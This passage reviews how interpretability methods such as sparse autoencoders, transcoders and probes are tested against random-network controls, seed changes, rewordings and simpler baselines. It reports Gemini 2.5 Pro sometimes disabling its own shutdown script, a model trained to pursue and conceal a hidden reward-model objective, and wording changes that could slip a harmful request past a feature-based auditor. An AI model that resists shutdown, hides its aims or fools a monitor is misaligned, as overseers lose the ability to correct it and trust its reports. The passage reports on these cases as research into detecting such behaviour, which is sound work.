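The error terms show how much a graph leaves unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which proposes an improved kind of transcoder, reports two scores on 100 prompts. Completeness, the share of influence on each part of the graph that doesn't come from error terms, was 0.902 for the new transcoder. Replacement, the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error term, was 0.617. A lower replacement score is to be expected, because a path can pass through an error term at any step. If 90% of the influence avoids errors at each of four steps, only about 66% avoids them at all four. The older transcoders had replacement scores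 of about 0.58, so the new one is an improvement, but more than a third of the influence still passes through error terms.

Gao describes Anthropic's method as giving up some rigour so that it can work on frontier models. Fixing the attention patterns is one way it does this. For the sentence about John and Mary, an attribution graph could show that heads copied "John" to the end, but not why they attended to "John" instead of "Mary", because the method holds their attention patterns fixed. In GPT-2 small, the duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads direct that attention.

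## Control experiments that expose false explanations

An attribution graph can look convincing partly because its features have sensible labels. A researcher can test whether this is misleading by applying the same method where there is nothing to explain, such as to a network with random weights. If the method still produces an equally good explanation, the quality of the explanation is no evidence that the trained network works as described. Similarly, drug trials use placebos because some patients improve on sugar pills, so improvement alone doesn't show that a drug works. An explanation that fails its control may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

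Earlier work on image classifiers showed that an explanation can look plausible even when it doesn't reflect what the network learned. A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. With some popular methods, the maps barely changed. A map of a bird photograph could still outline the bird, although the network could no longer recognise birds.

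In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the data instead of the network. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Within one dataset, these sentences often had something obvious in common, but in another dataset the same neuron seemed to stand for something else. A researcher who looked at only one dataset would have been satisfied with the explanation it suggested.

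### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as sums of a few features, need the same kind of check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of those models. Some of the random versions were the models before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the embeddings (the vectors that a model looks up for each token) or leaving them as trained.

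They also needed an input on which any SAE should fail, so they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector. This gave the same word a different vector every time it appeared.

They picked 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature after reading the texts that activated it most strongly. The language model then used the label to judge whether the feature had been active on marked words in a set of texts. For the largest model they tested, labels for the random networks did about as well as labels for the trained one, while labels for the noise did little better than guessing. The test separated trained from random networks more clearly for the smallest model, where the random networks scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks in *Towards Monosemanticity*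 (2023), but they used transformers with a single layer.

A network with random weights still has features to find because it processes the same word in much the same way each time. In one untrained network, the SAE found a feature that was strongest on the word "trainers", whether the text was about a tennis club, medical simulators or Asics shoes. The feature is easy to label, but the network did not have to learn anything to produce it.

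Suppose the input vectors are already sums of a few features, so that $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. A layer that multiplies $x$ by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, and an SAE can still find them. In experiments on artificial data, random MLPs also seemed to make their inputs sparser, even when the inputs were noise. Heap and colleagues could not say which effect matters more in transformers.

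Defenders of SAEs can reasonably reply that the SAE may be describing the random network correctly, since the network does little except pass on the structure of the text. But if so, a high score for a label does not show that the feature is part of anything the model learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores had hidden. For each feature, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

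$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In random models it stayed low. Some features of the trained model were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, which is much better evidence of learning than the average score.

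SAEs can also pass this kind of control. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, found far more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in ones with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because, unlike a rare word, a useful chess concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once need not appear as a rare and distinctive pattern in the input.

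### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE rather than the language model. In one version, they fixed the decoder, which holds the features' directions, at random values and trained only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. In the mildest version, they let the decoder's directions move during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

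They compared these with fully trained SAEs on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These SAEs are only partly random. In the stricter versions, half of each SAE trains freely, and in the mildest version, a direction's learned component can be three-quarters as large as its random one. Even so, the four tests barely distinguish directions learned freely from directions that had to stay near a random start, and researchers had used these same tests as evidence that SAEs find a model's true features.

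Gemma's true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point combined about 20 of them. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE reconstructed about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; one of the three found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, found 99.9% of the features.

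In real text, some features are far more common than others. When the researchers imitated this, all four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Real models may not represent 32 features per dimension, so these percentages may not apply to them. The bias toward common features is more worrying. Representing a feature that almost never occurs does little to improve an SAE's reconstruction, so an SAE could miss a mechanism for rare misbehaviour.

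### Retraining with another seed

Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that decoder directions tend to stay near their random starting points while the reconstruction quickly improves. If so, an SAE's features should depend partly on where it started. Researchers can test this by training again on the same data with a different random seed, which determines the starting weights.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) first compared two SAEs trained on one MLP of a small Pythia model. Each had 32,768 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An SAE's features have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair the features of the two SAEs one-to-one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it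 the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For a larger SAE, with 131,000 features and trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. An older type of SAE was more stable. Previous work had reported that over 90% of its features were shared in GPT-2, though with smaller dictionaries.

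Some of the features found by only one SAE had good labels. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but its partner in the other SAE was an unrelated feature with a cosine similarity of 0.10. The second SAE apparently lacked an interpretable feature that the first had found. This complicates Olah's idea of ruling out dangerous behaviour by listing all of a model's features, since each new run adds to the list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model really uses.

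Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more hopeful results. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%. Most features reappeared in nearly all the SAEs, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The average is hard to compare with the 42% figure because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and types of activation, and this one compared only decoders.

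The unstable features had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Their labels also tended to be more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, and GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy.

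Gerasimov and colleagues also think the unstable features reflect something real. Two SAEs may divide the same region of activation space along different lines, just as every position on a map can be described by its distance north and east of a starting point or by its distance northeast and northwest. Those two systems cover the same map but have no direction in common. In support of this explanation, the unstable features of one SAE spanned a region that largely captured the unstable features of others.

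That region had an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap would have occurred by chance. Even if the region is real, an auditor reads individual features and their labels, which changed between runs.

The researchers also pooled the features from several SAEs, removed duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations almost as well. This method makes it easier for two laboratories to get the same features, but it doesn't guarantee that the features are right or complete, because every SAE in the pool may have the same bias toward common features.

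### Labels written from the strongest examples

A label written from a feature's strongest examples can fit those examples perfectly but poorly describe the many texts that activate the feature only weakly. It can also be wrong about the strong examples. In one of Heap and colleagues' random networks, a feature was most active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. According to its label, the feature stood for nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something".

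A fairer test includes texts that the labeller did not see. Paulo and Belrose had a language model use each label to predict whether the feature was active on 100 texts where it was and 100 where it wasn't. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. The study does not separate strong activations from weak ones, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from labels that fit weaker activations less well. But even for the easier question of whether a feature is active at all, a typical label was clearly far from a full description. Gao's proposed test would be much harder because it requires predicting the strength of the activation at every token.

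### Rewording the sentence

If a feature stands for a meaning, it should usually stay active when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this on SAEs and transcoders for five small open models. They took Wikipedia sentences that each contained a word with several meanings and recorded the 20 features most active at that word. Then they changed the words before it. The mildest change was to replace one word with a synonym. In the strongest, a language model rephrased the sentence.

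To compare the two lists of features, $A$ and $B$, they used the Jaccard index,

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 have 12 features in common, $J$ is 12/28, or 0.43.

The researchers recorded the lowest and highest values of each coordinate of the activation vector across all the versions of the sentence. They then had a computer search the box defined by these ranges for the point with the least overlap, rather than only comparing the original sentence with each new version. The table shows the result for the worst layer of each model.

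| Model | SAE, one synonym | Transcoder, one synonym | SAE, full rephrasing | Transcoder, full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | not tested | 0.12 | not tested |

An overlap of 0.27 means that roughly 8 or 9 of the 20 features survived, and 0.70 means 16 or 17. GPT-2's transcoder was much more robust than its SAE, but in both Gemma models the SAE was more robust. These are also worst cases because there may be no sentence that produces a given point in the box. A point can combine the highest value of one coordinate from one version with the lowest value of another coordinate from a different version.

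This matters for one of the study's examples, the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B had biological labels, such as mold growth and cellular processes. A safety auditor who relied on these features might read the sentence as a request about growing a pathogen and block it. Ladner and Althoff considered one-word changes, such as "somebody" for "someone", and searched the region between the resulting activations for a point that weakened the four biological features. They found one where all four dropped out of the top eight. Only three of the original eight remained, and the new features had labels such as professional accountability and research methods.

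The paper introduces this as a synonym swap that turns "pathogen" culture into "workplace" culture, after which the auditor lets the request through. Its appendix supports a narrower claim, that the biological features disappear from the list at some point close to the original activations. The search was not required to find a sentence that produces those activations, so an actual synonym swap, such as changing "someone" to "somebody", may not fool the auditor.

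Ladner and Althoff also calculated how many of the top 20 features are guaranteed to stay in the top 20 everywhere within the box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can ever reach its lowest possible strength. For an SAE on GPT-2's sixth layer, this guaranteed only 2 to 3 of the 20 features, even after retraining designed to make the SAE more robust. More may stay in practice, because the calculation allows all the competing features to reach their highest possible strengths at once.

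Even a perfect SAE might not have kept all 20 features, since the model may process the new wording differently, and a faithful explanation ought to change when the computation does. GPT-2 changed its top prediction for the next token in 21% of the one-synonym cases. We can't subtract this 21% from the instability, because it comes from real sentences, while the overlap figures come from the worst points in a box. A model can also process a synonym differently without changing its top prediction.

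A better test of the SAE compares it with the model at the same point. Ladner and Althoff calculated an upper limit on the error that the SAE or transcoder could make in any coordinate, anywhere in the box. They also searched for actual errors and recorded the largest one they found. Both figures grew in later layers, so the growth in the upper limit was not just the result of an overcautious calculation.

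When Ladner and Althoff retrained the GPT-2 SAE to keep this worst-case error small, the guaranteed limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. However, the SAE did slightly worse on the original sentences, and in a separate test that allowed only very small changes to the activations, the typical limit rose from 11 to 30. The list of top features remained almost as changeable as before, which the researchers attribute to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording.

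### Explanations as statistical hypotheses

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Several spots in its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, some will appear to respond by chance. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for making so many comparisons, a correction that many studies of living brains also omitted at the time.

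*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar demonstration with a randomly initialized BERT. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The paper acknowledges that the usual statistical correction would probably remove the correlations. The correction would not remove the probe's result, because a random network preserves information about which words are in its input, and words such as "awful" help predict whether a review is positive. The probe's success is therefore real, but it is not evidence of what BERT learns in training.

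The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis and testing it against specific alternatives. The simplest version runs the same method on the trained network and on many copies with randomized weights. If 2 out of 99 random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the chance of such a result without training is about (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3%. Anyone with a network's code can run this control, but neuroscientists have no equivalent because they can't build a brain that is identical except for what it has learned. When the paper applied a test of this kind to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others became much weaker. For circuits, it cites *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* as the closest existing example.

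The paper calls passing this test "a low bar". Two incompatible circuits can both beat every random network, and controls of this kind can't distinguish between them. The paper therefore proposes that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the questions might be how ablating various attention heads changes the model's answer, the permitted explanations might be sets of heads, and the measure might be the error in predicting the logit difference. Researchers could then report how uncertain the explanation is and whether others fit equally well. If too many fit, they can permit only simpler explanations or use more varied interventions.

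This would make weak claims easier to spot, but it doesn't settle whether the usual questions about neural networks have unique answers. According to the paper, nobody has yet worked this out for most of those questions.

Researchers also have to choose a control that suits their claim. A network with random weights is a good control for the claim that training produced a feature. It is much less useful for the claim that a feature represents deception rather than, say, stories about liars, because a random network has learned neither. A copy of the model from partway through training might be better, if it has learned to interpret such stories but does not yet deceive anyone.

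## Comparisons with simpler methods

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's features against one. They can instead test whether the features are useful. If an SAE has divided a model's activations into the concepts the model works with, those concepts should help with some practical task at least as much as a simpler method that explains nothing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) argues that SAEs should be tested on real tasks that are hard to fake, because measures such as reconstruction error may have little to do with understanding. Such tests need a strong simpler method, or baseline, for comparison. Several apparent successes for SAEs disappeared when researchers tried a better baseline.

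### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind. The task was to tell from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, whether a user's request was harmful. The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, passages meant to trick a model into complying. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the test set had 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions not used in training.

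The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation vector, while the SAE probes could use only one or a few features. The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar data, because a probe that can use thousands of numbers can pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe limited to a few clear concepts, such as danger or violence, should pick up fewer of them.

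Instead, the linear probe was close to perfect even on the unfamiliar data, while the best single SAE feature did worse, although retraining the SAE on chat conversations helped. Probes with five or more SAE features closed most of the gap and were almost perfect on familiar data, but they transferred to the unfamiliar data less well than the linear probe.

Part of the explanation is that an SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction generally did slightly worse than one trained on the original activations. The team could not say what else was wrong. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the linear probe blends many concepts. Or Gemma may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it.

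The SAE was useful in preparing the data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the features that best separated the harmful and harmless collections seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, since the harmful one consisted entirely of instructions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE's help in finding the problem.

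### More datasets and stronger baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard probing methods would help a practitioner who picks whichever probe does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the tasks and done slightly worse on average as a result. SAE probes gave no average improvement when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, they also did worse on average than logistic regression, the usual linear probe, when some training labels were wrong or the test data was unfamiliar.

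A sensible label can make a feature seem more general than it is. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

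The choice of baseline also mattered. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the baseline still used only the last token. When it also used the whole prompt, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of datasets.

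Something similar happened when the researchers used SAEs to check their data. One feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of those labels turned out to be doubtful. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the dataset's label 25% of the time. On the sentences with doubtful labels, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the researchers later found that they could have spotted the same problem by looking at the sentences where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

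These results do not rule out better SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In a commentary on the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they accept that it is reasonable to pursue a more ambitious kind of SAE, but say this is different from believing that current ones are great. Their findings and DeepMind's are not fully independent, since Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies and both relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B.

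### Steering and detection in AxBench

A different group, at Stanford, compared a wider range of methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well each method could detect 500 concepts in text and how well it could steer two Gemma 2 models to bring those concepts into their answers. For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the user's instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

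$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. The table gives average scores for some of the methods.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
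| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs did badly even though the 500 concepts came from the labels of SAE features. Prompting has an advantage in steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The SAEs' loss to a simple difference between averages is stronger evidence against them.

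The features' labels caused much of the problem with detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

The table also shows that a high detection score proves little. Counting words works almost as well as the best methods, without using the model's activations. The linear probe is nearly the best detector, but pushing the model along the probe's direction has almost no useful effect. So a probe can beat an SAE at detection without identifying anything that the model uses to produce the concept.

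*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) reported better results for SAE steering than AxBench had. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench's feature labels, which a language model had written, were poor. They instead matched SAE features to the tags that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature that was active in most posts tagged "baseball" and few others would get that label. With features chosen this way, SAE steering came close to LoRA's AxBench score on several forums, though it remained below prompting.

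This is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that SAEs have caught up with LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which they think may be because a model understands the simpler labels better. LoRA could benefit in the same way. Some of the gain came from selecting better features, since the chosen features steered better than random ones even with their original labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with a feature as controlled damage to the model, and see its main value in research, where it can confirm that a feature causes what its label describes.

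### A benchmark for causal explanations

A method can succeed at a detection task without showing how the model works. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to test more directly whether methods explain a model's workings. Its tasks are addition and subtraction, the IOI sentences about who received a gift, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark specifies the alternative prompts used for patching, so researchers can't change a score by choosing different ones.

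One half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. A circuit $C$ in a model $N$ has a faithfulness of

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between two answers and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part ablated. Researchers have to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark plots $f$ against the share $k$ of connections in the circuit $C_k$, and measures two areas:

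$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A faithfulness of 1.2 improves the first score but counts as an error of 0.2 in the second. Researchers can use the first score to find the parts of a model that help with a task, while the second is better for learning how the model does the task, including which parts hurt its performance. The best methods either estimated each part's effect on the answer or learned which parts to keep. Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field.

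The other half tests how well methods find where a model stores a variable it uses in its computation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction from examples, did best. SAE features were no better than the individual numbers in the activation vector. This result is more damaging to SAEs than losing to a linear probe, because the test measures causal effects and SAEs are supposed to provide better units for explaining a model than those numbers.

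DAS's success also calls for caution, because the benchmark scores DAS on much the same thing that it is trained to do, and the misleading direction in GPT-2 small's MLP would have scored well too. In November 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reported on a competition based on the benchmark. Combining several methods and discarding parts with unstable effects both helped to find circuits. Non-linear methods made substantial gains in locating variables. But Sutter and colleagues had used sufficiently flexible non-linear maps to match algorithms to untrained networks, so a better score from a non-linear method is hard to interpret unless the same method fails on an untrained network.

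### Explaining a model's behaviour without its internals

Sometimes the simpler method is to read what the model wrote. DeepMind's interpretability researchers did this when they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes prevented its own shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems and had to run a command in a terminal to get each new one. It received a warning that requesting the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script on the computer, and it occasionally did so even when the prompt included a request to allow the shutdown.

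Gemini sometimes gave finishing its assigned problems priority over allowing itself to be shut down, which could have been a sign that it was trying to preserve itself. The researchers first read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before acting, because examining the internals of such a large model would have taken far more resources. In that reasoning, Gemini seemed confused. It had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not do both. The researchers then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything. Gemini complied every time, so they did not investigate further.

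The researchers tested a hypothesis with an intervention, as good interpretability research does, but their intervention was a sentence in the prompt. Their explanation does not show how Gemini weighs two instructions internally. It also depends on the written reasoning being a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour. A deceptive model could write misleading reasoning about its motives and comply whenever the instructions gave it no excuse not to. Nothing in this case suggested such deception, and the simple explanation was enough to answer the researchers' question.

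### What a lost comparison shows

These results are good evidence that current SAEs are a poor choice for detecting or steering toward a concept somebody can already name. It is less clear whether the results also show that SAE explanations are shallow.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed DeepMind's interpretation of the test for harmful requests. He argued that even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into understandable concepts with nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, that they generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. When a simple method matches an SAE, he thinks the main lesson is usually that the task didn't need interpretability. He also considers a linear probe a non-interpretability method when researchers use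 it only to classify.

Smith and colleagues agreed that any one of these failures is weak evidence, since it is hard to know in advance which tasks suit SAEs. They were more troubled that SAEs did poorly at all of probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models, and that the few clear successes were in rather contrived settings. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they work better than simpler methods. So they decided to put less effort into SAEs, though they did not think SAEs were useless.

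Another reader thought the test was unfair because it started from a human concept. Suppose Gemma has its own notion of harm, which matches the human labels most of the time. A linear probe trained on the labels will learn the human notion. An SAE that had correctly found Gemma's notion would score lower, although it would tell researchers more about Gemma. The reader suggested testing whether the features predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse after reading only part of a request. That would be a better test of understanding, because the predictions would be checked against the model's behaviour instead of human labels.

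Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't yet know which concept they are looking for. An SAE is at a disadvantage when the concept is known, as in detecting mentions of dogs or making a model flatter users less, because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, and a prompt can simply state the concept. But someone who wants to know which qualities make people click on a headline can't train a probe until they have some candidates. An SAE trained on headlines can supply them, including concepts such as protest or economic inequality, and researchers can check which ones predict clicks.

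The distinction fits most of the evidence, including the question marks in DeepMind's data. But discovery needs baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find a similar flaw in a collection of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They could also have found it by running logistic regression on ordinary web text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. A useful discovery also doesn't show that an SAE has explained a model. If a feature suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks, researchers can test this on new headlines, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the language model uses that feature.

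Marks sees more promise in tasks that lack suitable training data. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies but has learned to rely on their gender. If every female biography in the training data belongs to a nurse and every male one to a professor, the data can't separate profession from gender. A person could still read the labels of the classifier's features and remove those related to gender. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully, but later work showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. He accepts that this makes the result less impressive, though he thinks the argument still holds for harder cases, such as separating what a model believes from what it thinks a person wants to hear. One reader doubted that such cases would arise often, since researchers could put the same effort into creating better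 data.

### Whether task scores can measure understanding

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his DeepMind team's new approach, Nanda (2025) proposes that researchers judge their work by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger safety goal. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The team advises researchers to try prompting, steering and probes before anything more elaborate.

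One critic calls this approach a trap. Researchers who study a model's internals have to do that extra work and still compete with people who can use any method that improves the score. A project that teaches them something about the model but doesn't beat the baseline will look like a failure. The critic argues that, over time, only projects that improve scores will survive, and nobody will ask separately whether they produced any understanding.

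The critic's main example is the activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that it may describe things that aren't in the activations, and that they can't trace which part of an activation led to a given description. It could therefore do well on a task without giving a mechanistic explanation. The critic adds that it may also fail as a safety tool if it invents the thoughts researchers are using it to look for.

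The DeepMind team had already responded to the general complaint by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers who claim to understand why a model does something can make a falsifiable prediction and check it. In a more demanding version, one group trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, and another has to discover it. The team also warns that any proxy can become misleading. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" might do very well on a benchmark but miss every careful lie.

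Testing explanations with blind predictions largely answers the claim that task scores and understanding must diverge, because researchers get no credit for an explanation that merely sounds good. The critic's worry about which projects survive remains, since an explanation may take years to yield a prediction that nobody could have made by other means, while DeepMind's researchers aim to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working. A correct prediction is also weak evidence for a method if someone with access only to the model's answers could have made it too. In the shutdown case, for example, the successful prediction came from reading Gemini's written reasoning, so it would not have counted in favour of an SAE that suggested the same thing.

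## Blind tests on models with planted secrets

In a blind test, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden aim, or to know something it will not reveal. Investigators who don't know the secret then study the model and try to identify it. A persuasive explanation still fails if it names the wrong secret. The organisers can also measure how much access to the model's internals helps, by giving it to some investigators and giving others only a chat window.

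### The hidden-objective game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed such auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their target's hidden aim was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are networks that score a chat model's answers during training in place of human raters, and they have faults.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained in two stages. The first stage included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but one was avoiding telling users to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to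 act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An investigator might therefore notice the preference for chocolate without realising that it had the same cause as the bad medical advice.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for this success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which described the secret in plain English. The help from SAEs depended on that data too. In later automated versions of the game, investigators could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. An SAE might then be little more than a complicated way to search the training data. That could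 still be useful to developers, who have their own training data, but it would not help them find an aim that no document describes.

### Automated investigators

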